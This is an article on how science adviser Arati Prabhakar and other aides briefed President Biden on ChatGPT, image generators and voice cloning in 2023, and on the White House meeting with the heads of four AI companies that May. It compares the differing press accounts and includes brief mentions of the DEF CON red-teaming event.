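# Arati Prabhakar's briefings of President Biden on generative AI in 2023

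## Prabhakar's role and White House AI policy before the briefings

In the spring of 2023 Arati Prabhakar, President Joe Biden's science adviser, and other White House aides showed Biden what ChatGPT and an image generator could do. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed requests in fluent text, on 30 November 2022. On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google at the White House, and Biden dropped in. People remember these two events mainly because Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on artificial intelligence (AI), on 30 October 2023. In TIME's *Arati Prabhakar* (2024), a profile for the magazine's list of influential people in AI, Harry Booth wrote that the order "might not have happened" without Prabhakar. Whether that is right depends partly on how much power a science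 adviser has and how much the administration was already doing about AI when ChatGPT appeared.

### Prabhakar and her office

Prabhakar is an engineer and applied physicist who has divided her career between government research agencies and Silicon Valley. She came to the United States from India at the age of three and became the first woman to earn a doctorate in applied physics at the California Institute of Technology, according to *Her job* (Harvey, 2024). Academic research did not suit her. In an interview quoted in *Biden Picks Former NIST and DARPA Head Arati Prabhakar as Science Adviser* (Thomas, 2022), she said that science's verbs were "know" and "understand", while hers were "solve" and "create". From 1984 to 1986 she studied microelectronics research at the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress neutral technical analysis, but she did not want to stay because she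 "wanted to pick a direction and go".

Prabhakar joined the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's main research and development agency, and became the founding director of its microelectronics office. In 1993, when she was 34, President Clinton picked her to lead the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. She left in 1997 and spent about fifteen years in industry, most of them at U.S. Venture Partners, a venture capital firm that backed technology companies. She returned to DARPA under President Obama and directed it from 2012 until January 2017.

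Her work at DARPA gave her an early view of machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer writes. In *The State of US AI Innovation and Readiness* (2024), a talk at the Washington think tank Brookings, she recalled that DARPA was already using machine learning to spot patterns in cyber intrusions and to search an Ebola survivor's antibodies for promising treatments. She and her colleagues thought then that the technique was bad at speech, translation and text, but a decade later ChatGPT surprised people with its handling of text.

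Biden nominated Prabhakar in June 2022 to direct the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The previous director, the geneticist Eric Lander, had resigned that February after reports that he had verbally abused staff, and his deputy Alondra Nelson had run the office since then. Prabhakar took over on 3 October 2022, eight weeks before the release of ChatGPT. She also joined the cabinet and held the title of assistant to the president.

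Congress created the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 1976 to advise the president. The office's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* describes its work as coordinating science policy between agencies, helping the budget office review federal research spending each year, and giving the president technical analysis on major policies. Prabhakar told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Arati Prabhakar* (2023) that OSTP also housed the National AI Initiative Office, which Congress had set up. OSTP does not regulate companies. In Issues in Science and Technology's *How Does This Country Do Big Things?*, the editor Lisa Margonelli asked Prabhakar how the office could lead on AI "without statutory power". Prabhakar did not dispute the premise. She said OSTP had first drawn the White House's attention to AI, and that its job afterwards was "technical ground truth",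 which meant helping people understand what the technology is, what it can and cannot do, and how it is playing out in the world. Typing requests into a chatbot in front of the president fits that description.

A science adviser can brief the president, bring people together and help write an executive order, but she cannot sign the order, make rules for companies or pass a law. An executive order directs the executive branch under existing laws, and a later president can revoke it. Harvey noted that making AI safeguards permanent would take an act of Congress. Prabhakar did have access to the president, and Harvey judged that few people had as much power to advise him on how science and technology should figure in federal policy.

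She also co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside experts in science, engineering, technology and medicine. Its April 2024 minutes, *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024), list 28 members, including the mathematician Terence Tao and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. PCAST has no authority over agencies or firms, but its members can advise the president in person, and they met him privately about AI in April 2023.

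Jeff Zients became Biden's chief of staff in February 2023, as interest in ChatGPT was surging. Bruce Reed was deputy chief of staff. In *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, a June 2023 account for CNN, Diamond reported that both men were in the Oval Office when an aide typed prompts into ChatGPT for Biden, and that several people later credited Zients with speeding up the AI work. Vice President Harris chaired the meeting with the chief executives.

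### What chatbots and image generators do

Generative AI, which includes ChatGPT and image generators, is software that produces new text, images, sound or code from patterns learned in large amounts of data. Prabhakar explained the technology in November 2023, in a speech opening Cuéllar and Prabhakar's *The Future of AI Governance* (2023), an event at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. She described today's AI models as systems that people "train on data and then use to make statistical predictions". Generative AI was one example of a much larger class. Other models learn from sensor readings, scientific measurements or financial records, and predict things like the weather or whether a borrower will repay.

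A chatbot predicts the next bit of text. Its model has a vocabulary of many thousands of words and word fragments. When a user types a request, called a prompt, the model computes the probability that each of these comes next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all of the probability falls on "Paris". The program adds one of the likely candidates to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete, whether it is a legal brief or a song.

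A chatbot stitches together estimates of which fragments best respond to the prompt, though it may look as if it is stitching together pieces of information, "like search results on steroids", as Prabhakar put it. She concluded from this that good training data helps but does not guarantee good output. Nothing in the process checks whether a sentence is true, and a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one.

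Most image generators of the time worked differently. Their developers added random visual noise to enormous numbers of captioned pictures and trained a model to predict the noise so that the program could remove it. To make a new picture, the program started from pure noise and removed it in many small steps, each guided by the user's written description. The result could look like a photograph of an event that never happened.

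In an August 2023 interview with the Associated Press, published by Fortune as *White House science adviser says new safeguards...* (2023), Prabhakar acknowledged that nobody could fully inspect AI systems, calling them "black box in nature". She added that models trained on human data sometimes pick up its bias. She liked to compare AI with medicine before clinical trials, when anyone could sell a powder that might cure or kill the buyer. Doctors still cannot predict exactly how a drug will act in every cell, she argued, but trials let them learn enough to use it safely, and AI needed tests that could do the same. Developers built guardrails into their chatbots to prevent harmful answers. At the Carnegie event, she said users had broken many of them within days or weeks of release.

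All these statements date from after the spring of 2023, so they show how Prabhakar understood the technology later that year, not necessarily what she told Biden in the Oval Office.

By 2022, AI was already used to choose the advertisements people saw online, set airline ticket prices and help decide mortgage applications. But it was "a little hidden", Prabhakar said at Brookings, and with chatbots and image generators it was suddenly "in your face". A person turned down for a mortgage might never learn that a model had played a part, whereas anyone could ask ChatGPT a question in ordinary language and judge the answer for themselves. Prabhakar thought generative AI had captivated millions because people communicate through text, images, audio and video.

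Through ChatGPT, the general public also came to share concerns about AI that specialists had held for years. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had worked at OSTP until the summer of 2022, told Diamond that ChatGPT had served "to democratize the fear". Diamond also reported that by early April 2023 it had been clear inside the West Wing for weeks that AI should be a top priority. If so, ChatGPT's popularity had already drawn the White House's attention to AI when aides showed Biden the chatbot. In Hendrix's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Arati Prabhakar* (2024), Prabhakar said Biden and Harris "really turned their focus to AI" in the spring of 2023, but she did not name a month or an event.

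### The policy already in place

The Biden administration's main AI policy before the briefings was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which OSTP published on 4 October 2022. That was Prabhakar's second day in the job, so it was written under her predecessors. The law firm Akin Gump explained in *White House Reveals Long-Anticipated 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2022) that the 73-page document covers automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. Typical examples are software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers.

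OSTP organised the Blueprint around five principles. Systems should be safe and effective. They should not discriminate. People should be protected from abusive uses of their data. They should be told when an automated system is being used on them and how it affected the outcome. They should also be able to turn to a person when the system fails or when they would reasonably prefer one. OSTP wrote the Blueprint before chatbots reached the public, but the principles are broad enough to apply to them.

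The Blueprint had no legal force. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy stated in a disclaimer that it is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy", and Miller noted in *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products that they must address...* (2023) that it contained no specific enforcement actions. Prabhakar still saw it as useful guidance while the technology changed quickly, and called it a statement of what the country values.

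NIST, the agency that Prabhakar had led in the 1990s, released Tabassi's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) on 26 January 2023. Congress had directed the agency to write the framework, a practical guide for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. It divides the work of managing AI risks into four functions. An organisation sets up rules and responsibilities (govern), works out where a system will operate and whom it could harm (map), tests and tracks those risks (measure), and decides what to do about them (manage). A bank could follow these steps before letting a model score loans, but it would not have to. NIST offered the guidance "for voluntary use", according to its press release in Dark Reading, *NIST Risk Management Framework Aims to Improve Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

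Prabhakar promoted this work publicly before the chief executives came to the White House. At the Summit for Democracy on 30 March 2023, she announced a NIST resource centre that would build on the framework, according to Ambrose's *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities* (2023). She also described a plan to give researchers shared computing power and data, because rich companies were driving the leading research. "We need AI to do much more than just serve business interests," she said.

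Early in 2023, Biden had also signed an executive order directing federal agencies to root out bias in the AI they used and to combat algorithmic discrimination, the unfair treatment of people by automated systems. Unlike the Blueprint and the NIST framework, the order was binding, though only on agencies. It might have indirectly affected companies that sold software to the government, but it imposed no duty on companies building chatbots for the public.

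The Blueprint, the framework and the order on bias placed no legal obligations on AI developers. When OpenAI and Anthropic released new models in March 2023, none of these measures required either company to test them for dangerous abilities first or report anything to the government. General law still applied to businesses that used AI. In April 2023 the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and two other enforcement agencies reminded the firms they regulate of this. Prabhakar later summarised their message as using AI "doesn't get you off the hook". But those laws covered harms such as fraud and discrimination, whatever tool had caused them, and set no standard for the models.

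Several outside advisers to the White House told Diamond that the Blueprint had laid an important foundation, but that they had worried during this period that the administration was not giving AI policy enough attention. A member of the National AI Advisory Committee, another panel of outside experts, said that six months earlier the answers in such an interview would have been "very different", and described a "wake-up call" inside the government since ChatGPT took off. Diamond did not name these advisers. They spoke in June 2023, when the White House was already moving quickly, so hindsight may have sharpened the contrast.

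## The demonstrations and briefings given to Biden

### The joke behind the prompts

The ChatGPT demonstration in the Oval Office grew out of a joke. On 21 March 2023 Biden presented the National Medal of Arts to Bruce Springsteen, the singer from New Jersey. According to the official transcript, *Remarks on Presenting the National Medal of Arts* (2023), Biden mentioned a lawsuit between New Jersey and his own state, Delaware, and said that "Delaware owns the Delaware River to the high-water mark in New Jersey". He added that, for all he knew, he could claim Springsteen as part of Delaware.

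The lawsuit was a real case, New Jersey v. Delaware (2008), in which the Supreme Court ruled that Delaware could block a natural gas terminal that BP wanted to build on the New Jersey bank, because its pier would have reached into Delaware's part of the river. Biden got one detail wrong, since Delaware's territory there stops at the low-water mark on the New Jersey side. The Court had settled that boundary in 1934 in an earlier case of the same name.

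### The Oval Office session

Within a few weeks of the ceremony, aides used the lawsuit to show Biden what ChatGPT could do. Diamond published the first detailed account on CNN in June 2023. Prabhakar, who was in the room, said more in 2024 to Wired's Steven Levy, TIME and The Verge. Together, these accounts give a fairly full picture, though none covers everything.

The group asked ChatGPT about the case and then had it explain the dispute as if to a first grader. In the Wired interview, as reported by Quartz, Prabhakar recalled the answer as "OK, kiddo, let me tell you, if you had a fight with someone". They next asked for a legal brief, and got what she described as a "very formal legal analysis", and then for a song in Springsteen's style. Diamond wrote that the lyrics began to appear instantly in front of the president.

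The tasks were well chosen because Biden could see how the tool differed from a search engine without being told how a language model works. A search engine could have found the ruling, but it could not have turned the same dispute into an explanation for children, a legal document and a set of lyrics within minutes.

Biden also saw an AI-generated picture of his dog Commander sitting behind the president's Resolute desk in the Oval Office. *Biden used ChatGPT for the first time. Here's how that went* (Varanasi, 2024) listed the picture among the tasks that Prabhakar and Biden gave ChatGPT. That can't be right, because ChatGPT could not make pictures until OpenAI connected it to an image generator in October 2023. Quartz described the picture as a demonstration of an image generator, which is consistent with that timeline. Diamond did not mention a picture, so Biden may have seen it on another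 day.

Prabhakar recalled that Biden's first reaction was, "Wow, I can't believe it could do that." Quartz reported that he already knew about the technology and that the demonstrations gave him "direct experience" of it. In TIME, Prabhakar said he "immediately went to" how people were going to use it, what other countries were doing, and its implications and risks. Diamond reported that the meeting also covered AI's impact on cybersecurity and jobs, and that Biden ended it by reminding his aides that AI should be a top priority. Neither Diamond nor Prabhakar reported what anyone said about cybersecurity or jobs.

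### Where the accounts disagree

The Verge's interview with Prabhakar, *Biden's top tech adviser says AI is a 'today problem'* (2024), adds a short exchange about the song. The five accounts compare as follows.

| Account | Date of the session | Who gave the prompts | Order of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, June 2023 | Early April 2023 | An aide typed | Summary of the ruling, song |
| Quartz, 2024, from Wired | Not given | Biden first, then Biden and Prabhakar | Question about the lawsuit, first-grade explanation, brief; picture mentioned separately |
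| Varanasi, May 2024, from Wired | "Last spring" | Prabhakar and Biden | First-grade explanation, brief, song, picture |
| The Verge, July 2024 | Not given | "We" | Song only |
| TIME, September 2024 | Six months before the executive order | "They" | Question about the case, first-grade explanation, brief, song |

Levy's article in Wired put the session in March 2023, while Diamond put it in early April. The prompts drew on the Springsteen joke, so the session cannot have taken place before 21 March, and the two dates are at most about two weeks apart. Early April is more likely, because Diamond was writing less than three months after the event and said that Biden had made the joke "weeks earlier", which would be an odd way to describe a gap of a few days. TIME's "six months prior" would literally mean the end of April, but it seems to be a round number. None of the three gave an exact date.

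The order of the tasks matters less. Diamond skipped the first-grade explanation and the brief between the summary and the song, perhaps because the song made a better opening for his article. TIME and Varanasi's article both put the song after the brief. A reporter summarizing a partly remembered afternoon could easily have produced any of these versions from the same events.

The account of who typed changed as people retold the story. On 4 May 2023, White House officials said only that Biden had tried ChatGPT, according to O'Brien and Boak of the Associated Press. Diamond then reported that an aide had typed while Biden and his advisers watched. A year later, Quartz wrote that Biden asked about the lawsuit "for his first prompt", and Varanasi's headline described him using the chatbot himself. In her quotes in these articles, Prabhakar never said that Biden typed. She told The Verge that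 "we had to write a Bruce Springsteen song", and "we" could mean anyone in the room. Biden may well have suggested a question aloud. But only Diamond specified who typed, and his is also the earliest detailed account, so it deserves the most trust.

The Verge's interviewer also exaggerated the song, suggesting to Prabhakar that she had generated a Springsteen "soundalike", and she corrected him: "It was text". The interview's introduction called her the first person to show Biden ChatGPT, and TIME also wrote that she had demonstrated it for him. Diamond named her only as one of the aides present, alongside Zients and Reed. She may have led the session while someone else typed, in which case all the accounts would be roughly right. However, the articles that give her the leading role are based on interviews with her, and no one else who was in the room has publicly confirmed it.

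No official record appears to settle these points. Biden listed the administration's earlier AI meetings in his opening remarks to AI experts on 20 June 2023, *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He named the session with his science council and the visit of the chief executives, but not the demonstration. The next day the White House circulated Diamond's article in a press round-up, *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers* (2023), but reproduced only a passage about the June meeting. If the White House kept notes or a calendar entry, they are now presidential records, which the public can begin to request in January 2030.

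None of the accounts mentions anyone checking ChatGPT's answers for errors. Prabhakar told TIME that the case was "relatively obscure" but that Biden knew about it, so he could have compared the answers with what he knew, but his own version of the boundary was wrong. In Diamond's wording, the prompt was for a summary of "the Supreme Court's New Jersey v. Delaware ruling", with no year given. More than one ruling has that name, so ChatGPT could have summarised the wrong one or blended them.

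The legal brief was the task with the greatest risk of error. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm over a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The brief in the Oval Office may have been accurate, but Prabhakar praised its formal style, which ChatGPT could get right while getting the law wrong. The session showed Biden how fluent and flexible ChatGPT was but, as far as anyone has reported, gave him little evidence of how reliable it was.

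### The science council on 4 April

On 4 April 2023 Biden discussed AI with PCAST, his council of outside science advisers, in the State Dining Room. *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers* (2023) is the official transcript of the meeting's opening. Nobody has said whether the meeting came before or after the ChatGPT demonstration, but if Diamond's date is right, the two may have been only days apart.

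Biden began by teasing the reporters for being so calm, guessing that they thought artificial intelligence was watching them. He then said that AI could help with disease and climate change but might also threaten society, the economy and national security. He said technology companies had a responsibility to make sure their products were safe before releasing them. He cited social media as an example of the harm technology can do without safeguards, especially to young people, and asked Congress to pass a privacy law.

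As the session turned private, a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous. "It remains to be seen," Biden answered. "It could be." The answer made headlines for its caution, but it was milder than his prepared remarks, which had treated harm from AI as something the government had to address. Ambrose reported that the scientists then met Biden privately to discuss the opportunities and risks, but what they told him is not public.

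Biden told the council that as vice president he used to keep its predecessors late because he wanted to learn more. His interest in such meetings therefore predated ChatGPT, and his engagement at a science briefing in April 2023 does not by itself show that a chatbot had changed his mind.

The council discussed AI with Biden again. An Associated Press article published by Fortune (2023) on 30 October reported that the council had focused on AI at two meetings and that the cabinet had discussed it at two. The council's second meeting was probably the one in San Francisco on 27 September, shown in a photograph published by Michigan Public (2023). The Associated Press also described two scientific briefings without giving their dates. In one, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist told Biden how AI could help explain the origins of the universe. In the other, a scientist showed him how AI could model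 extreme weather such as 100-year floods, now that climate change has made past records less reliable. These briefings had little to do with chatbots, and they gave Biden reasons to want more AI, not only to restrain it.

### The outside experts on 20 June

On 20 June, Biden met eight technology experts from universities and advocacy groups at the Fairmont Hotel in San Francisco. Prabhakar and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, sat beside him. The guests included Fei-Fei Li, who co-directed Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the Berkeley chemist Jennifer Doudna, and Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. Two prominent critics of social media companies also attended, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology and Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media.

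Diamond reported that the point of the June meeting was to hear from people outside the industry. Some of the coverage the White House collected, however, described the participants as technology leaders, and the news agency UPI expected "several big tech executives". The official transcript can add to the confusion, because the note at its end names the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. The note includes them because Biden mentioned their May visit.

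Some of them, however, had ties to the White House. A 2023 Politico profile of Reed, *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, reported that he had helped set up Harris's organisation in 2018 and had advised Steyer's. Reed had also hosted Harris and his colleagues in the West Wing that spring. Biden was therefore hearing in person from people whose arguments had already reached one of his closest aides.

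"I have a lot to learn," Biden told the group before the reporters left. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford who took part, told the San Francisco Chronicle that the president was "very engaged" and asked good questions. Reich's account is more credible than the usual praise from staff because he did not work for Biden, though White House guests seldom say afterward that the president was uninterested. Months later the Associated Press reported that Biden had told the advocates in the hotel ballroom, "This is important. Take as long as you need."

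In an August 2023 interview published by Fortune, Prabhakar said she had spoken with Biden about AI "several times". She said he was "laser-focused" on understanding what the technology was and how people were using it, and then went straight to its consequences. She called the conversations "very exploratory, but also very focused on action". In her account of the Oval Office session in TIME a year later, Biden also asked first about uses and then about risks. Both accounts come from Prabhakar, so the second does not independently confirm the first. She also had an obvious reason to describe her boss as curious and decisive.

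### Fake images and cloned voices

Biden had other sessions like the one with the Springsteen song. In July 2023, Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* reported that aides "regularly" walked him through demonstrations of the latest AI applications. Zients said the president constantly asked about the implications of AI in meetings on national security, the economy or civil rights. The article did not specify which applications Biden had seen or how often the demonstrations took place. It appeared as the White House was announcing seven AI companies' voluntary commitments, when officials were keen to show that the president took the subject seriously.

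In October, Reed told the Associated Press that Biden "was as impressed and alarmed as anyone". He said the president had seen fake images of himself and of his dog, and had seen "how it can make bad poetry". Reed's mention of the dog supports Prabhakar's story about Commander. The bad poetry may be the Springsteen lyrics, although Reed did not say so, and Diamond's account suggests the song was better received.

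Reed also said that Biden had seen and heard voice cloning, which uses AI to imitate a person's voice from a short recording. He said three seconds of speech were enough to produce "an entire fake conversation". Microsoft researchers had described one such system, VALL-E, in January 2023. They trained it on about 60,000 hours of recorded English, represented as sequences of short sound codes. Given a three-second sample of a new speaker and a sentence to say, VALL-E predicted the codes for that speaker's voice saying the sentence, much as a chatbot predicts the next piece of text. Another program then turned the codes back into sound.

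Harris and his colleagues gave Reed the same three-second figure when they visited him that spring, according to the Politico profile. They told him that generative AI would soon be able to mimic voices that way and instantly find holes in computer code. Reed later said that voice cloning was "one thing that keeps me up at night", because people might stop answering the phone if they could not tell a real caller from a fake. Zients worried about the more immediate problem of scammers using cloned voices to cheat old people.

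In *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), delivered on 30 October, Biden described seeing an imitation of himself. After saying that fraudsters could take a three-second recording of a person's voice, he added that he had "watched one of me" and that his reaction had been "When the hell did I say that?" The audience laughed, and he insisted that such an imitation could fool the person being imitated as well as their family.

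It is not quite clear what Biden had seen, because he was talking about voices but said "watched". Shivaram, in *Biden's legacy on AI policy*, a December 2024 radio report for NPR, took him to mean a deepfake video, which is made with AI and appears to show a real person saying or doing something. That is probably right, since The Daily Beast's summary of an NBC News report also mentioned a deepfake video. In the same report, aides said that Biden had experimented with both ChatGPT and voice cloning, which leaves open whether he had used the tools himself or watched someone else use them.

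Cabinet members also tried ChatGPT at a meeting in the summer of 2023, according to the Politico profile. One of them asked it to make a bioweapon, and it refused. This was closer to a test than anything known to have happened in the Oval Office session, but a single refusal of a blunt request is weak evidence of what a more persistent user could have obtained.

A cloned voice probably gave Biden a more direct sense of the danger than a song about a river boundary could, because a president has particular reason to fear a convincing recording of something he never said. But no one has publicly dated the voice-cloning demonstration, so it may have come well after the spring, and after Biden had met the heads of the companies building the technology.

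## The meeting with four AI chief executives on 4 May 2023

### The invitation and the guests

Prabhakar sent the four chief executives their invitation. *Biden races to come up with AI plan*, published by Axios on the morning of the meeting, included an extract in which she proposed "a frank discussion of the risks we each see" in the AI that companies were building or would soon build. She also wanted to discuss how to reduce those risks, and how the government and the companies could work together so that Americans would benefit from the technology.

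A senior official told reporters that the companies had often talked about their responsibilities and that the White House wanted to discuss "how they're going to fulfil those pledges", according to Today in the Markets' *Tech executives meet senior US officials for ‘frank discussion’ of AI risks* (2023). The official argued that getting companies to make today's systems safe before release would also help with the far more powerful ones likely to follow, but did not outline any new regulation.

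McCabe wrote in the New York Times report *White House pushes tech CEOs to limit risks of AI* that the meeting was the first time the White House had gathered the heads of the major AI companies since the release of ChatGPT. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had left Google the same week so he could speak freely about the technology's dangers.

The four executives were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. The White House readout, the official summary issued afterwards, lists ten people on the government's side:

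- Kamala Harris, the vice president
- Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary
- Arati Prabhakar, the director of OSTP
- Jeff Zients, the chief of staff
- Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff
- Mike Donilon, a senior adviser to the president
- Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser
- Susan Rice, the domestic policy adviser
- Lael Brainard, the director of the National Economic Council
- Stuart Delery, the White House counsel

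Harris hosted the meeting, and Biden only dropped in. Some articles presented it as Biden's meeting. *President Biden meets with AI CEOs at the White House* (2023), an Ars Technica article reposted by Creative Collaboration, began by saying that he "held a meeting" with the executives. Prabhakar's role is harder to judge because, although she sent the invitation and attended, none of the reports published at the time quotes anything she said there.

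### The measures announced that morning

Hours before the executives arrived, the White House announced three measures. Under one of them, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023), the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, would spend $140 million on seven new National AI Research Institutes, bringing the total to 25. The new institutes would work on subjects such as climate, agriculture, public health and cybersecurity.

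The second measure was a public test of the companies' models in August at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. It was a form of red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. Seven developers agreed to take part: Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. Thousands of visitors and AI experts would try out the models on a platform built by Scale AI and see how well the models conformed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's risk framework. The developers could then fix any faults found.

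The companies had agreed to the test "consistent with responsible disclosure principles". Under these principles, which come from computer security, a researcher reports a flaw to the maker and gives it time to fix the problem before telling the public. Today in the Markets noted that the wording did not make clear how much the companies would reveal, and that OpenAI had refused to publish basic technical information about GPT-4, its newest model. By typing prompts, a visitor could discover that a model gave dangerous advice, but not what data it had learned from.

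Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology welcomed the test as a way for skilled people to examine the models "in one kind of big burst". But she told the Associated Press that a one-time event might be less thorough than a long audit (O'Brien and Boak, 2023, *Vice President Kamala Harris is meeting with the chiefs of Google*).

Third, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending and management, promised draft rules on how the government develops, buys and uses AI, which the public could comment on that summer. Mollman (2023), in *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn’t invited*, pointed out that the government's purchasing policies could influence the whole market for AI products.

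The White House had announced all three of these measures before the meeting began, so none of them came out of it. Three of the seven companies in the DEF CON test, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Stability AI, had no representative there.

### In the Roosevelt Room

The group met in the Roosevelt Room, a conference room across the hall from the Oval Office. McCabe wrote that officials talked to the executives for "more than an hour". The Ghana Report's *White House tells tech CEOs they have ‘moral duty’ on AI* called it a two-hour meeting, as did a newsletter published that day, The AI Daily Brief's *President Biden Has Used ChatGPT*. These two reports also share a quote from Altman, so they may have taken the two-hour figure from the same news agency.

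Official records do not show exactly when Biden joined the meeting. At 12:57 p.m., Kane (2023, *Pool Reports of May 4, 2023*) relayed a White House notice about his visit to the other journalists covering the president. Biden must have come in before then, but the notice does not give the meeting's start or end time.

A short video posted to Biden's Twitter account is the only public recording of what he told the executives. He said he had come by to thank them. "What you're doing has enormous potential and enormous danger," he said, adding that he knew they understood that. He hoped they could "educate us" on what was most needed to protect society and to advance the technology.

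Biden's visit sounds sterner in the White House readout than in the video remarks reporters quoted. The White House wrote that he had dropped by "to underscore that companies have a fundamental responsibility" to make their products safe before release. He may have said so off camera, but in the quoted remarks he thanked the executives and asked for their advice. The trade publication MeriTalk went further than the readout with its headline, *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility*. The Associated Press thought the White House had signalled "a collaborative approach with the industry", which fits Biden's recorded words better.

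The discussion covered three subjects, according to the readout. The first was openness. Officials wanted companies to tell policymakers and the public more about their AI systems. OpenAI and some other developers kept their training data secret, which made it harder to work out why a chatbot gave biased or false answers, or whether it had learned from copyrighted work. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told the Associated Press that companies might not have good records to disclose. A firm that fears being sued over its training data has little reason to track that data carefully. Developers also build new systems on top of older ones, so gaps in the records carry over into the new ones.

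The second subject was how to evaluate, verify and validate AI systems. In engineering, verification usually means checking that a product meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does the job its users need. Both are difficult for a chatbot, because people use it for thousands of tasks and nobody can fully specify a good answer. Officials had not solved this problem themselves when they asked the companies about it. In April, the administration had begun a review of the technical standards needed to make sure AI systems worked as intended.

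The third was security against attack. A trained model is a set of files, and a thief who copies them can run it without the developer's safeguards. According to that morning's fact sheet, the government had already enlisted its cybersecurity experts to make sure that leading AI companies had access to the best ways of protecting their models and networks.

In *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, Harris (2023) said she had told the executives that companies have "an ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" to ensure that their products are safe and secure. She linked this to her time as California's attorney general, when she had set up a privacy enforcement unit and worked to protect old people from online scammers. The legal responsibility meant only complying with existing laws. She also said that she and Biden were committed to "advancing potential new regulations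 and supporting new legislation", without naming any.

### What the companies agreed to

The chief executives promised very little. According to the readout, they agreed with officials that "more work is needed" on safeguards and committed to keep engaging with the administration. Officials also called on them to act in line with the Blueprint and the NIST framework, but the White House did not report that any of them agreed to do so. It also did not announce any promise to publish training data, allow outside audits of models or delay releases until models had passed a test.

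Altman told reporters afterwards that "we're surprisingly on the same page on what needs to happen". The remark is hard to interpret, because he and the officials could have agreed that AI needed safeguards but disagreed about who should write them. Diamond reported in June that most leading AI companies wanted Washington to regulate their industry, though their proposals and motives differed.

The other executives said even less. Pichai answered "yes" when reporters asked whether the meeting had been productive, and Nadella ignored their questions, according to Fox News' *Tech companies silent on details of AI meeting with Biden*. When Fox News asked the companies for details, OpenAI declined, Microsoft said it had "nothing to share" and Google did not reply. Anthropic sent one sentence saying it was honoured to have met Harris and looked forward to continuing the conversation. Almost everything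 known about the discussion therefore comes from the White House, which had an interest in making it sound substantial.

Politico reported that the White House asked the companies to return in a month with proposed rules. The request does not appear in the readout or in Harris's statement, although she said she looked forward to "the follow through and follow up in the weeks to come".

Politico's report does not necessarily contradict Axios, which had written that morning that officials had discussed involving the companies in "self-policing the technology" but that the idea was not on the day's agenda. Officials could have kept the discussion to the three planned subjects and still given the executives homework at the end. The two reports are also about slightly different things, because a company can propose rules for the government to enforce as well as rules for itself.

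Later events make the request plausible. By 20 June, Diamond reported, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others were expected to announce privacy and safety commitments in July, "crafted in coordination with the White House". A one-month deadline would have fallen in early June, but the companies did not publish their voluntary commitments until 21 July, so they either missed the deadline or used it for a first draft. The meeting may have started the work on the commitments, but the Axios report shows that officials had thought about self-policing before the executives arrived.

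Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, told the Associated Press that the White House needed to take stronger action because companies were already building these AI systems into thousands of consumer products. He thought the next couple of months would decide whether the United States led on AI policy or left that to others, as it had with online privacy. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, a law that would bind companies, though it might not take effect for years.

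McCabe expected the first concrete steps in Washington to come from law enforcement agencies. The day before the meeting, Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, had warned in a New York Times essay that without proper regulation AI could entrench the power of the biggest technology companies and give scammers a potent tool.

### The missing guests

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was the most obvious company missing from the meeting. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had recently called AI the company's largest single investment. Mollman reported that an administration official told CNN the meeting was for "companies currently leading in the space, especially on the consumer-facing product side".

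That explanation was reasonable for Meta, which spent heavily on AI research but did not expect to bring its generative AI to market until later in the year. It fit Anthropic less well, because few consumers had heard of the company and Fox News described it as still working on its own chatbot. But the official said "especially", so a popular product may not have been a firm requirement, and Anthropic's models were among the most advanced. Meta was soon included, as one of the seven companies that made the July commitments.

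Researchers who study AI's harms had a more serious complaint. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper she co-wrote on the risks of large language models. She wrote on Twitter that the White House had filled a room with "the dudes who gave us the issues", who had fired people like her for talking about the risks. In reply to Biden's words, Elizabeth Renieris, an AI ethics researcher at Oxford, said the executives were not the people who could tell him what was most needed to protect society. She thought even one critical expert would have made the meeting more honest and productive. The author Brandeis Marshall suggested a counter-meeting with four organisations, including Hugging Face and the Algorithmic Justice League.

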